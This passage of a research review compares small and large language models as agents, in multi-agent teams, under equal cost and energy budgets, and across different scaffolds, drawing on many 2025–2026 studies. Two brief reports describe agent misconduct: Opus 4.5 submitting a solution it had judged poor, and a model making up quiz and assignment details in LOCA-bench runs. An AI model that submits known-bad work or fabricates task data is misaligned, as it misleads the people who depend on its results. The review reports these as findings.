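Their scores also show how much a stronger model helps in each setup. The table gives the lead of GPT-5 mini over GPT-5 nano and of Gemini 3 Flash over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in percentage points:

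| Models and domain | Lead of the stronger model, one agent | Lead of the stronger model, team of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, airline | 32.0 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5, retail | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, telecom | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini, airline | 2.0 | −7.3 |
| Gemini, retail | 2.7 | −16.0 |
| Gemini, telecom | 57.3 | −1.3 |

The stronger model's lead shrinks in five of the six rows, and in all three Gemini rows the stronger model does worse in a team. Google hasn't disclosed the models' sizes, but if the stronger model is also the larger one, these three results are reversals.

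The token budget probably explains much of this. Yang and Shi limited each team to four times the output tokens of a fairly long single-agent conversation. Gemini 3 Flash teams ran out of tokens in 51% to 68% of conversations, depending on the domain, compared with 31% to 58% for Flash-Lite teams. These unfinished conversations account for most of Flash's loss relative to working alone. On telecom, Flash succeeded in 91% of single-agent conversations but in none of the team conversations that ran out of tokens.

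Removing the limit helped, but not enough to make the team worthwhile. In the three combinations where a single agent was weakest, the team roughly tied with it in two and lost to it by 10 points in the third. In one of the ties, the team used 5.5 times as many output tokens as the single agent.

The team was also seriously handicapped because its orchestrator had no access to the definitions of the database tools, so it often ordered actions that didn't exist or used the wrong argument names. The second agent carried out only 25% of the orders to change the database exactly as written, far below the 90% that Yang and Shi had required in their published plan. Giving the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment. The results are therefore good evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams in general.

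In a third setup, Yang and Shi had one agent plan and review its own steps under the same budget as the team. On telecom with Flash-Lite, it succeeded in 36% of conversations, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. Planning and reviewing therefore did not cause the team's low success rate. But this agent could see the tool definitions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the team's drop came from dividing the work and how much from hiding the tools.

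The result also depends on which model simulates the customer. Only two combinations were clearly below 45%, and a third, GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, was near it. That third combination was a tie with the customer model Yang and Shi chose, but the team won by 10 points with the benchmark's usual customer model.

Yang and Shi also tried to measure how the benefit of a team changes with the model's capability. They measured each model's capability on the two domains that weren't being compared, because plotting the benefit against the single agent's score in the same domain produces a downward slope even if there is no relationship. A lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the apparent benefit of the team by the same amount. With 20 tasks, luck alone typically moves a score near 45% by about 11 percentage points.

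The estimated slope was −0.41, so the team's benefit fell by 4.1 points for every 10-point increase in capability. The 95% confidence interval, −1.51 to +0.68, includes slopes that by the reasoning above would roughly mean flattening (between 0 and −1), reversal (below −1) and steepening (above 0).

Customer service may suit teams of agents badly because the customer reveals information a little at a time, so an orchestrator can't divide the work in advance. That makes the tasks more like PlanCraft than financial analysis, and suggests that a task's structure can matter more than how well a single agent does on it.

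### When small models gain nothing from company

The 45% rule implies that the weakest models should benefit most from working in teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with models whose sizes are public. In its experiments, one to eight copies of a model discussed exam questions in three rounds. Each copy had its own personality and area of expertise and saw the whole conversation, and the first copy gave the final answer.

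The 7B and 8B models consistently failed to improve as the group grew, while the 70B and 72B models generally improved at first and then got worse. A moderate number of agents therefore widened the gap between large and small models (steepening). But too many agents could greatly lower a large model's score. With eight agents, Llama 3.1 70B scored 27 points lower on some reasoning questions than it did alone.

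Longer conversations don't seem to explain the decline. When Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. However, each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times. The rise from 61% to 73% is six more correct answers out of 51, many of them to the same questions, so the best number of agents is very uncertain.

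In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern on command-line tasks with GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. Their smallest team had a solver, a tester who could send work back, and a summariser. The next added an agent to explore the environment and another to approve the result, and the largest also separated planning from solving. GPT-5 mini improved with each step from one agent to five, then did worse with seven, partly because runs timed out. Sander and colleagues conclude that extra agents help only above a minimum level of model capability.

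On similar command-line tasks, Kim and colleagues found that a centralised team scored 19% lower, in relative terms, than a single agent. One likely reason the two studies differ is that Sander and colleagues let spending grow roughly in line with team size, while Kim and colleagues gave every system the same budget.

Adding agents could help only models in a middle range of ability. A model may have to be good enough to give clear instructions and use other agents' messages, but still make enough mistakes for those agents to correct. In that case, adding agents would increase the benefit of a larger model among weak models and reduce it among strong ones. Gray and colleagues suggested a similar middle range for code translation. No experiment has yet tested enough model sizes from one family on the same agent tasks to show how the benefit of adding agents changes with model size.

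Strong models can also work poorly together. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. *CoAct* tested a simpler way for agents to communicate and found that, beyond small teams, adding agents or using a more capable model did not always improve performance.

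### Instructions for working together

If neither small nor large models have a good way to collaborate, a scaffold can supply one. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned a cooperative cooking game into a benchmark for teams of language models. The workshop paper *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* used this game to study how the scaffold affects collaboration between models of different sizes.

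When the scaffold included clear instructions on how to collaborate, performance rose with model size, whether a model worked with a copy of itself or with a different model. Without those instructions, the models struggled to develop effective ways of working together, and performance no longer rose with size.

Here, a more helpful scaffold made size matter more. The instructions may have removed an obstacle that had stopped models of every size. A larger model may be better at planning a meal, but that hardly helps if neither cook knows when to ask for an ingredient or hand one over. Tools may have had a similar effect in the first GAIA experiment by Żywot and colleagues.

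An instruction that supplies a missing convention, like the sentence that helped Ministral 8B in AgentFloor, may help any model that can otherwise do the task. But an instruction that demands extra reasoning, like Liu's planning block, can overload a small model. When larger models do no better in a multi-agent system, the cause may therefore be a missing convention. Repeating the test with an explicit collaboration protocol would show whether it is.

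## Small and large models at equal cost

Most of the comparisons so far let every model make the same number of attempts, so the larger model usually cost more to run. With a fixed budget, a smaller model can take more steps or make more attempts, so it may perform better overall without being better at any single step. This wouldn't show that returns to parameter scaling are flat, because measuring those returns means giving each model the same number of attempts. But whoever pays for the models often cares more about how they perform at equal cost.

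Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, give a simple rule for choosing. Suppose that one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability S, that attempts are independent, and that a perfect verifier recognises a success. A budget B pays for B/c attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − S)^(B/c). The best model for a large budget is therefore the one with the highest value of

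−ln(1 − S) / c

If a small model succeeds 30% of the time at 10 cents an attempt and a large one 60% of the time at 50 cents, their values per dollar are 3.6 and 1.8. For 50 cents, the small model gets five attempts and has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 60% for the large model's single attempt. The lower price would not make up for a much lower success rate. If the small model succeeded only 10% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be 41%.

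### Extra attempts or extra parameters

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a model from Google's PaLM 2 family with one about 14 times larger on 500 competition maths problems. The smaller model could use extra computation to search through partial solutions, guided by a process reward model (a verifier that scores each step of a solution). Alternatively, a version of it fine-tuned to correct itself could write a series of revised answers. Snell and colleagues chose the best settings for each of five difficulty levels. The larger model answered each question once.

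They matched the two models on total computation, including training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. A model with M times the parameters therefore costs M times as much both to train and to run. If the developer of the small model spends the difference on test-time compute, the small model can use

M + 3(M − 1) / R

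times as much computation per question as it otherwise would, where R is the number of tokens it will generate in its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14, this is about 258 times as much when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22.

The small model generally outperformed the large one on easy and intermediate questions, or when R was low, but generally did worse on the hardest questions, or when R was high. Extra computation barely helped on questions the small model could hardly ever solve.

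Low values of R apply to a developer who is deciding what to train and expects little use. Someone who runs an existing open model doesn't have to train it, so the second term disappears and the small model gets only 14 times as much computation, which is close to the least favourable of the three cases. Snell and colleagues also didn't count the computation they used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question.

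### A 1B model, a 405B model and a judge

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that a small model beat a larger one across a far wider size gap on the same 500 problems. Llama 3.2 1B solved 26.0% with a single answer and 72.2% with a search budget of 512. Llama 3.1 405B solved 71.4% with a single answer, four problems fewer than the 1B model with search. On AIME24, a harder competition, the 1B model solved 3 of 30 problems and the 405B model solved 7. A 3B model with search beat the 405B model on both tests, 75.6% to 71.4% and 9 problems to 7.

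The small models had help from other models. In one of the search methods, the small model proposes several next steps, a process reward model scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. The reward models in the study had between 1.5B and 72B parameters, so the reward model could be much larger than the model it scored. Because some of the 1B model's solutions didn't mark the final answer properly, a 32B model also extracted its answers.

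The published comparison of computation seems to leave out the reward model that judges the solutions. It gives 3.07 × 10^17 operations for the 3B model and 4.25 × 10^17 for the 405B model. The first figure equals what the 3B model alone would need to write 256 solutions of 400 tokens to each of 500 problems. If a reward model also read all of that text, the total would be about 2.4 times the 405B model's with a 7B reward model and about 18 times with a 72B one. The small model may still be a good choice for someone who can't run a 405B model, but the claim that it beats the larger model with less computation is doubtful.

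In the same study, Liu and colleagues also ran the larger Qwen2.5 models with search, which gives better evidence on returns to size. Going from 0.5B to 72B added 52.2 points without search and 15.4 points with it. The 72B model failed 76% less often than the 0.5B model without search and 65% less often with it. By both measures, size helped less with search, although the tests were single maths problems rather than agent tasks.

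The size of the model that writes the answers may matter less partly because there is a large model elsewhere in the scaffold. With search and a 72B judge, Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.0%, almost as high as the 72B model's 91.8%. With a 7B judge, it scored 88.0%.

### Why small models save less than their size suggests

Counting only operations on the parameters leaves out memory traffic, which is a major burden for long answers. To write a token, a model refers back to every earlier token. It stores a record of each one in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again, but the chip has to fetch this cache from memory for every new token. Over an output of 1,000 tokens, it fetches 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 entries, or about 500,000. Over 2,000 tokens, it fetches about 2 million, so doubling the output quadruples the memory traffic.

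Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, put this into a cost formula. With their terms grouped and some symbols renamed, it is

C = 2kPL + rkDL(2T + L) + IDL(2T + kL)

P is the number of parameters the model uses per token, k is the number of attempts, T is the length of the prompt, L is the length of each output, and D is the size of the cache per token. The constant r depends on how many parts of the model share each cache entry. I is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one unit of data.

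The first term is the work done with the parameters, the second is the work done with the cache, and the third accounts for fetching the cache. All attempts at a question share the prompt's cache, so k doesn't multiply T in the third term. The formula leaves out fetching the parameters, because a busy server fetches them once for thousands of requests. For outputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that the cache terms are 10 to 1,000 times the parameter term.

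Small models save much less memory on the cache than on the parameters. Qwen3-0.6B's parameters take up 1.2 GB, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same number of tokens is 8 GB, only 2.3 times as large. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by about 18%.

If fetching the cache were the only work, one 32B answer would take as much work as about 2.3 answers of the same length from the 0.6B model, or one answer 1.5 times as long, since the work rises with the square of length. Sadhukhan and colleagues give a less extreme example. Generating 8,000 tokens with a 14B model takes as much work as generating 24,000 with a 4B model when they count only the parameters, but only as much as generating 9,000 when the cache dominates.

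They then looked for the best use of a given budget on competition maths and programming problems, with Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. Below about 14B, switching to a larger model was a better use of the budget than longer reasoning or more attempts. The 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models at equal cost even when the budget was so small that accuracy stayed below 40%. From 14B upwards, longer reasoning and more attempts were the better use of the budget. In a series of Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7B.

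The difference between 14B and 7B shows that the threshold depends on how the models were trained and on the size of their caches. It can also change with the software. Sparse attention, which fetches only the most relevant part of the cache, makes the resources needed grow roughly in proportion to length again. With an idealised version of it, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models became the best choice over a wider range of budgets.

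The result also assumes a data centre that serves many requests at once. On a personal computer with one user, fetching the parameters can be the largest part of the work, and Sadhukhan and colleagues say that smaller models may suit that setting better. So the 10- to 30-fold saving that Belcak and colleagues cite for small models may be accurate for short calls or local use but too high for long reasoning in the cloud. Agents could resemble either case. Their individual replies are often short, but T includes the record of all their earlier steps, and the model has to consult that record for every token it writes.

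Time can be a constraint separate from cost. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) timed 1.5B, 7B and 14B reasoning models on maths problems. Accuracy rose with time and then levelled off. One of the 14B models ran only 1.7 times as fast on four graphics cards as on one, and the 1.5B models ran more slowly on several cards than on one. Adding hardware therefore doesn't always let a small model do more reasoning in the same time.

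### Energy per completed task

An agent that fails still uses energy, time and money. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) therefore compares models by the resources they use per completed task, and derives the task length at which a small model stops using less than a large one.

Let e be the energy a model uses per step and p its per-step success rate. Without checks along the way, an attempt at n steps uses en and, as before, succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that starts again until it succeeds therefore needs 1/p^n attempts on average. The energy per completed task is

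en / p^n

A small model with values e₁ and p₁ uses less than a large one with e₂ and p₂ if e₁n/p₁^n is less than e₂n/p₂^n. Cancelling n and rearranging gives (p₂/p₁)^n < e₂/e₁, and taking logarithms gives

n < ln(e₂/e₁) / ln(p₂/p₁)

The earlier pair of models get 90% and 99% of steps right. If the small one uses a tenth of the energy per step, it uses less energy per completed task on tasks of up to ln 10 / ln 1.1, or about 24 steps. On a 20-step task, the small model needs 8.2 attempts on average and the large one 1.2. If one step of the large model uses one unit of energy, they use 16 and 24 units per completed task, so the small model's tenfold advantage per step shrinks to 1.5-fold per task. On a 30-step task, they use 71 and 41 units, so the large model uses less. If the small model got 95% of steps right, it would use less energy on tasks of up to about 56 steps.

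The limit exists because the agent has to redo the whole task after an error. If a perfect verifier checked every step and the agent repeated only the failed ones, each model would use en/p per task, and the small model in this example would use one-ninth as much as the large one at any task length. Siraj and Barbati therefore suggest splitting long tasks into short parts that can be checked separately.

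They count each failed attempt as a full attempt, which overstates the small model's usage if agents often stop at the first error. Measurements in *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) support the assumption for some tasks. On goals that required reasoning, each failed attempt used 0.91 to 1.08 times as much energy as a goal completed on the first try. Energy per call hardly changed, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the energy used by failed attempts.

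A low price per attempt doesn't help when an action, such as a payment, can't be repeated. If a task allows only one attempt and must succeed 90% of the time, a model that gets 95% of steps right can handle at most 2 steps, and one that gets 99% right can handle at most 10.

Siraj and Barbati tested the formula with 15 open models from 0.6B to 27B, on one consumer graphics card. In the order task, the agent kept the running total of a customer's order, much like the running sums of Sinha and colleagues. In the tools task, it made changes to a customer's five orders through tool calls and had to remember the results, because the tools replied only "ok". Each model did 15 runs of 150 steps on each task. The table shows the energy that some of them used per completed task, in kilojoules:

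| Model | Order task, 20 steps | Order task, 50 steps | Tools task, 20 steps | Tools task, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | none completed |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 | none completed |
| Ministral 3 8B | 2.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.2 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 12.2 |

In the order task, the 3B Llama used about a tenth as much energy as the 27B model at 20 steps, and the 27B model was never the most efficient choice at any length up to 150 steps. But smaller models did not always use less energy. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kilojoules per completed task, while Qwen3 8B used 10.4. In the tools task, where errors were more common, the 27B model became the most efficient at about 50 to 60 steps. The length at which a larger model becomes more efficient therefore depends heavily on the kind of task.

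The formula's predicted crossing point fell within the 95% interval of the observed one in 72 of 88 cases. This is limited evidence for the formula, because Siraj and Barbati estimated the per-step success rates from the same runs. Some of the figures for long tasks are also based on very few successes, and both tasks are artificial, with steps that are all alike.

Energy per step also grew over 150 steps, by up to four times for the smallest models but by a quarter or less for the largest. The *Kinetics* formula probably explains this, because a small model's cache is much larger relative to its parameters. If so, small models would lose some of their energy advantage on long tasks even without making more errors.

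### Budgets in tests of agents

The ideal test would give models of several sizes from one family the same budget on realistic agent tasks. The 2026 tests come close, but each lacks at least one of these features.

In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models in one simple scaffold on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified and measured the graphics-card time each model used. They compared the 30B GLM-4.7-Flash with the 355B GLM-4.7 in most detail. On issues that would take an engineer under 15 minutes, the smaller model solved 62% and the larger solved 77%. On issues that would take over an hour, the smaller solved 2% and the larger solved 36%.

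By Dong and Shigida's rule, the 30B model would be more cost-effective on the easy issues if an attempt cost less than about two thirds as much as one by the 355B model. On the hardest issues, it would have to cost less than about a twentieth as much. Even this estimate favors the small model, because the rule treats all issues in a group as equally hard. The 30B model solved only one of the 45 hardest issues (2%), and it might fail the other 44 even after many attempts.

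Zhou and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate a system that tries the small model first and starts again with the large one after a failure or a timeout. The system solved as many issues as the large model alone and used 16.4% less graphics-card time. Knowing each issue's difficulty in advance would have raised the saving to 17.9%. The saving is modest because the system runs both models on every issue the small model can't solve. Users would also need a way to recognise wrong solutions that the small model returns before the timeout.

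A smaller model isn't always cheaper per task. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the most successful model under 40B, but Zhou and colleagues didn't use it as the first stage because the Qwen models took many more turns and therefore more time. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 nano had the lowest price per token but needed an average of 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, compared with 56 calls and 47 minutes for DeepSeek-V3.2. Failed runs took four times as long as successful ones. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a large model's success rate on 40 tasks was 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points higher than a small model's. The large model cost about 3 cents more per task, but only because its price per token was higher.

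A model with more parameters does not always cost more to run. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) found that a 122B Qwen model repaired less code than a 27B one, but the 122B model uses only about 10B parameters per token, so it may have been cheaper to run. The paper also cautions that its comparisons of cost and quality come from runs without a controlled budget.

Two studies fixed the budget, but neither isolates the effect of model size. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) gave four models 600 seconds each to find faults in text-based programs. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive, made about 53 calls, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 13. No model was best on every measure, and the number of steps a model completed mattered most. A small, fast model could do well under such a limit, but the sizes of most of these models aren't public.

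Dong and Shigida gave each model up to $2 per problem on 216 programming-contest problems and compared repeated single answers with a coding agent that could run and debug its programs. Repeated answers solved more problems for every model and at every budget. The agent still solved fewer when its budget was split among three shorter runs. So a scaffold also has to be worth its cost, and a small model may gain more from extra attempts than from extra tools. This result probably doesn't carry over to repairing a large program, where a model has to look through the files before it can write a solution. The contest's own judge also checked every answer, and few real tasks have such a check.

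*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures progress in Elo points per token and finds that coding agents reach a point where continuing a run gains no more than starting a new one. Splitting the token budget at that point worked better than one long session or many short ones. If a small model stalls early, a larger token budget may therefore help little unless the scaffold also restarts the model.

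Cost per completed task is a better guide than cost per run, but it doesn't account for tasks that the cheaper model can't complete. *Claw-Eval* (2026) divides the cost of three runs by the share of tasks that a model solves in all three. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 costs $2.67 per task and Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.31, so Opus is about nine times as expensive, compared with almost thirteen times per run. But Flash reliably solves 48% of the tasks and Opus 71%, so Flash's lower cost doesn't help someone who needs a task that only Opus can do.

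Cost per solved task is even more misleading on hard tasks, because a model can keep it low by solving only the easiest ones. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), it ranges from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra. Between 83% and 99% of each model's cost went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't. Stopping early on tasks the agent won't solve could save far more than paying less per token.

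A developer can also spend the budget on different models for different jobs. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) tested all 81 planner-solver pairs of nine models on HotpotQA. With Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, the agent got 31.7% of questions right. With the 8B Ministral 3 as planner and Opus as solver, it got 74.3%. Opus was the worst of the nine planners because it often answered from memory instead of passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. If told to delegate, Opus might no longer do worse than the smaller planner. Without such an instruction, the cheapest planner was also the best, and the money was better spent on a strong solver.

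## How much the scaffold matters for frontier agents

The companies behind the strongest models rarely disclose parameter counts, and a newer model may be better because of its training alone. Tests of frontier agents can therefore show whether the scaffold matters less as models become more capable, but not whether it matters less as they get larger.

If good scaffolds help weak models more than strong ones, they narrow the gap between them. Larger models in a family are usually more capable, so a narrower gap would probably also mean a smaller benefit from size.

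### Easy and hard questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the prediction that stronger models depend less on the scaffold before collecting any data. The test covered five models and three scaffolds. One scaffold was the ReAct loop. In another, the model wrote a plan and a fresh call carried it out. The third used the same model as planner, actor and rater, with the rater reviewing progress. Each combination had three attempts at 53 easier and 86 harder GAIA questions. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

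| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap between the ReAct loop and the planner, actor and rater shrinks from Haiku, the weakest of the three Claude models, to Opus, the strongest, as predicted. On the harder questions, Opus has the largest gap in the table, scoring 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This difference is probably partly because Opus already got more than 80% of the easier questions right in the ReAct loop, which left less room to improve.

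The 28-point gap is uncertain, partly because a software fault stopped many of the Claude runs, mostly in the two scaffolds with a planner, and the table excludes those runs. Counting them as failures cuts the gap for Opus to 14 points. The two planning scaffolds also had a web search tool, while the ReAct loop had a browser, so better search may account for some of the gain. Opus benefited about equally from both planning scaffolds, which had identical tools.

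When Haiku had to write the whole plan first, it got 22.6% of the easier questions right, 23 points less than with its best scaffold. The plan-first scaffold gave Gemini its best score on the harder questions, 86.0%. Separate planning therefore widened the gap between a weak model and a strong one, as planning prompts did in several of the experiments with small models.

### A hundred lines of Python

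The best evidence that strong models need little scaffolding comes from mini-SWE-agent. It has only about 100 lines of code, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding scaffolds. It runs a simple loop, gives the model a command line as its only tool, and keeps the whole history in the model's input. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare models and say they don't tune it for higher scores.

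According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the benchmark's software issues using mini-SWE-agent as of September 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. A more elaborate scaffold could add at most 3 points to Opus 5's score.

The choice of scaffold mattered more for older models. In results collected by Guo and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% in its worst scaffold to 53.6% in its best, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%. The best result has 30% fewer failures than the worst in the first range and 16% fewer in the second, so the effect shrinks both in percentage points and as a share of failures. However, the second range mixes two models and covers only three scaffolds, which don't include the one that did worst with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

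METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) finds no statistically significant difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding scaffolds and the general-purpose ones METR normally uses, even though longer tasks leave more room for improvement. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a ReAct loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the results. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and carries out the highest rated, in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

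These products may have been at a disadvantage because people usually check in on them as they work, but METR ran them without a user. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering further help, although nobody was there to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

Strong models may also behave much the same in different scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in mini-SWE-agent and two scaffolds with more tools. One model, Inkling, spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching in all three. For every model, testing the code after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success. If habits like these come from the model's training, a scaffold may only need to make them possible.

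A poor scaffold can still lower a frontier agent's score substantially. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either scaffold. Sonnet failed 41% less often than GPT-5 in SWE-Agent and 25% less often in the general-purpose scaffold.

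Evaluators can also raise scores by improving their own setup. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that results improved significantly after it upgraded its setup in February 2026. The upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so it doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

### When a full agent framework helps or hurts

The largest gain for a frontier model comes from CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers. It is one of the benchmarks on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, run by a team at Princeton University. The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and for *Claude Code* complete the comparison:

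| Success rate, % | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain from Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | −8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | 35.6 |

The newer model solves four fewer of the benchmark's 45 tasks than the older one in CORE-Agent, the scaffold the team had built for this benchmark, but 16 more in Claude Code. The four-task difference could be chance.

The team first published only the lower scores for Opus 4.5. According to the post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini sent them much better results from Claude Code about a week later. The team then corrected some grading errors by hand, which raised the score from 77.8% to 95.5%, and declared the benchmark solved. Anyone relying on the first results would have badly underestimated the model.

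The same model did worse in another of Anthropic's own frameworks than in a ReAct loop. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) sets office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from emails and course pages, and varies how much information the agent has to read. With 128,000 tokens to read, Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of the tasks in the ReAct loop and 26.7% in Claude Agent, which can summarise its history and start sub-agents.

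The transcripts of these runs suggest why. On some tasks, the model started many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed. Their useless replies filled its input, so it had to restart and do the work itself, and it eventually made up some of the quiz and assignment details. With 75 cases at this length, the 7-point drop is only about one standard error, so the transcripts are better evidence than the scores.

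Adding programmatic tool calling alone improved Opus 4.5's score more than the whole framework did, raising it to 40.0% with the researchers' version and 49.3% with Anthropic's. With this method, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result, which keeps long intermediate outputs out of the model's input.

Zeng, Huang and He conclude that frontier models benefit more than open ones from additions to the scaffold, but their results vary by addition. A memory tool raised GPT-5.2's score by 5.3 points and lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's by 2.7, which widened the gap between them. Programmatic tool calling raised GPT-5.2's score by 10.6 points and DeepSeek's by 13.3, which narrowed it. A memory tool gives the model something else to manage, whereas programmatic tool calling reduces its work. DeepSeek also had the shortest input limit of the models tested, so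 it may have had the most to gain from saving input space.

### How much each setting explains

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied several settings of a single scaffold and measured their effects in one study. Their agents had to find and operate a published scientific model, such as one that predicts how RNA molecules fold. The settings were the amount of information given about that model, how the agent handled its reasoning, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and the size of the language model. The three Qwen3.5 models had 35B, 122B and 397B parameters, and each uses only a small part of them per token.

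There were 432 combinations of these settings. Each one ran five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. On three of the tasks, the score was how much of the distance between the language model alone and the scientific model the agent closed. The table shows the percentage of the variance in this score that each setting explains once the others are accounted for:

| Setting | Classifying DNA | Measuring galaxies' redshift | RNA folding |
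|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.3 | 29.6 | 26.0 |
| Model size | 8.0 | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Time limit | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Instructions to check | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Much of the remaining variation is chance. Across the three tasks, differences between configurations account for 39% of the variance, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration account for the other 61%.

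Information had the largest share on every task, but these percentages depend on the options the researchers chose. The information given to the agent ranged from nothing about the scientific model to a full recipe for the task. With the recipe, every completed redshift run matched the scientific model's own score, whatever the time limit. Few developers can supply such a recipe for a new problem. A wider range of language models, or a narrower range of hints, would have given model size a larger share.

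The table also understates the value of time, because the roughly one-fifth of runs that hit the time limit have no score. Among completed runs, extending the limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the small model's score by 6.7 percentage points and raised the large model's by 2.5, which widened the gap between them. This is partly a selection effect, since a longer limit lets weaker runs finish. The small model's drop disappeared when Wiedmann and colleagues kept only configurations with at least three completed runs at every limit.

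The settings' order of importance also changed with the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than information on all three tasks. A developer who tuned an agent on Qwen and then switched to Claude would prioritize the wrong settings.

Telling the agent to check its answer had almost no effect. But when it was given a tool that scored its answer against the correct one, the 122B model closed 92% of the distance instead of 82%. Real tasks seldom come with such a good verifier, but the result suggests that a scaffold can help an agent in ways that a prompt can't.

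On the fourth task, a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions, the scaffold made agents perform much worse than the language model alone. The language model got 96.7% right by itself, but the agents averaged 68.5% because nearly all of them used the available specialist model, which was weaker. Claude Sonnet 5 did no better as an agent, with 67.9%.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to separate the effects of models and scaffolds using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Price and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation in performance. Adding the scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model did. This probably understates the model's share, because stronger models tend to cost more, so price already accounts for some of their effect. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the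 benchmark's.

### Seven scaffolds and one task

The scaffold can greatly change the cost of running an agent even when the outcome is the same. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested seven scaffolds and five models on one GitHub task. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. A script then checked the results, so the study didn't rely on the agent's own report.

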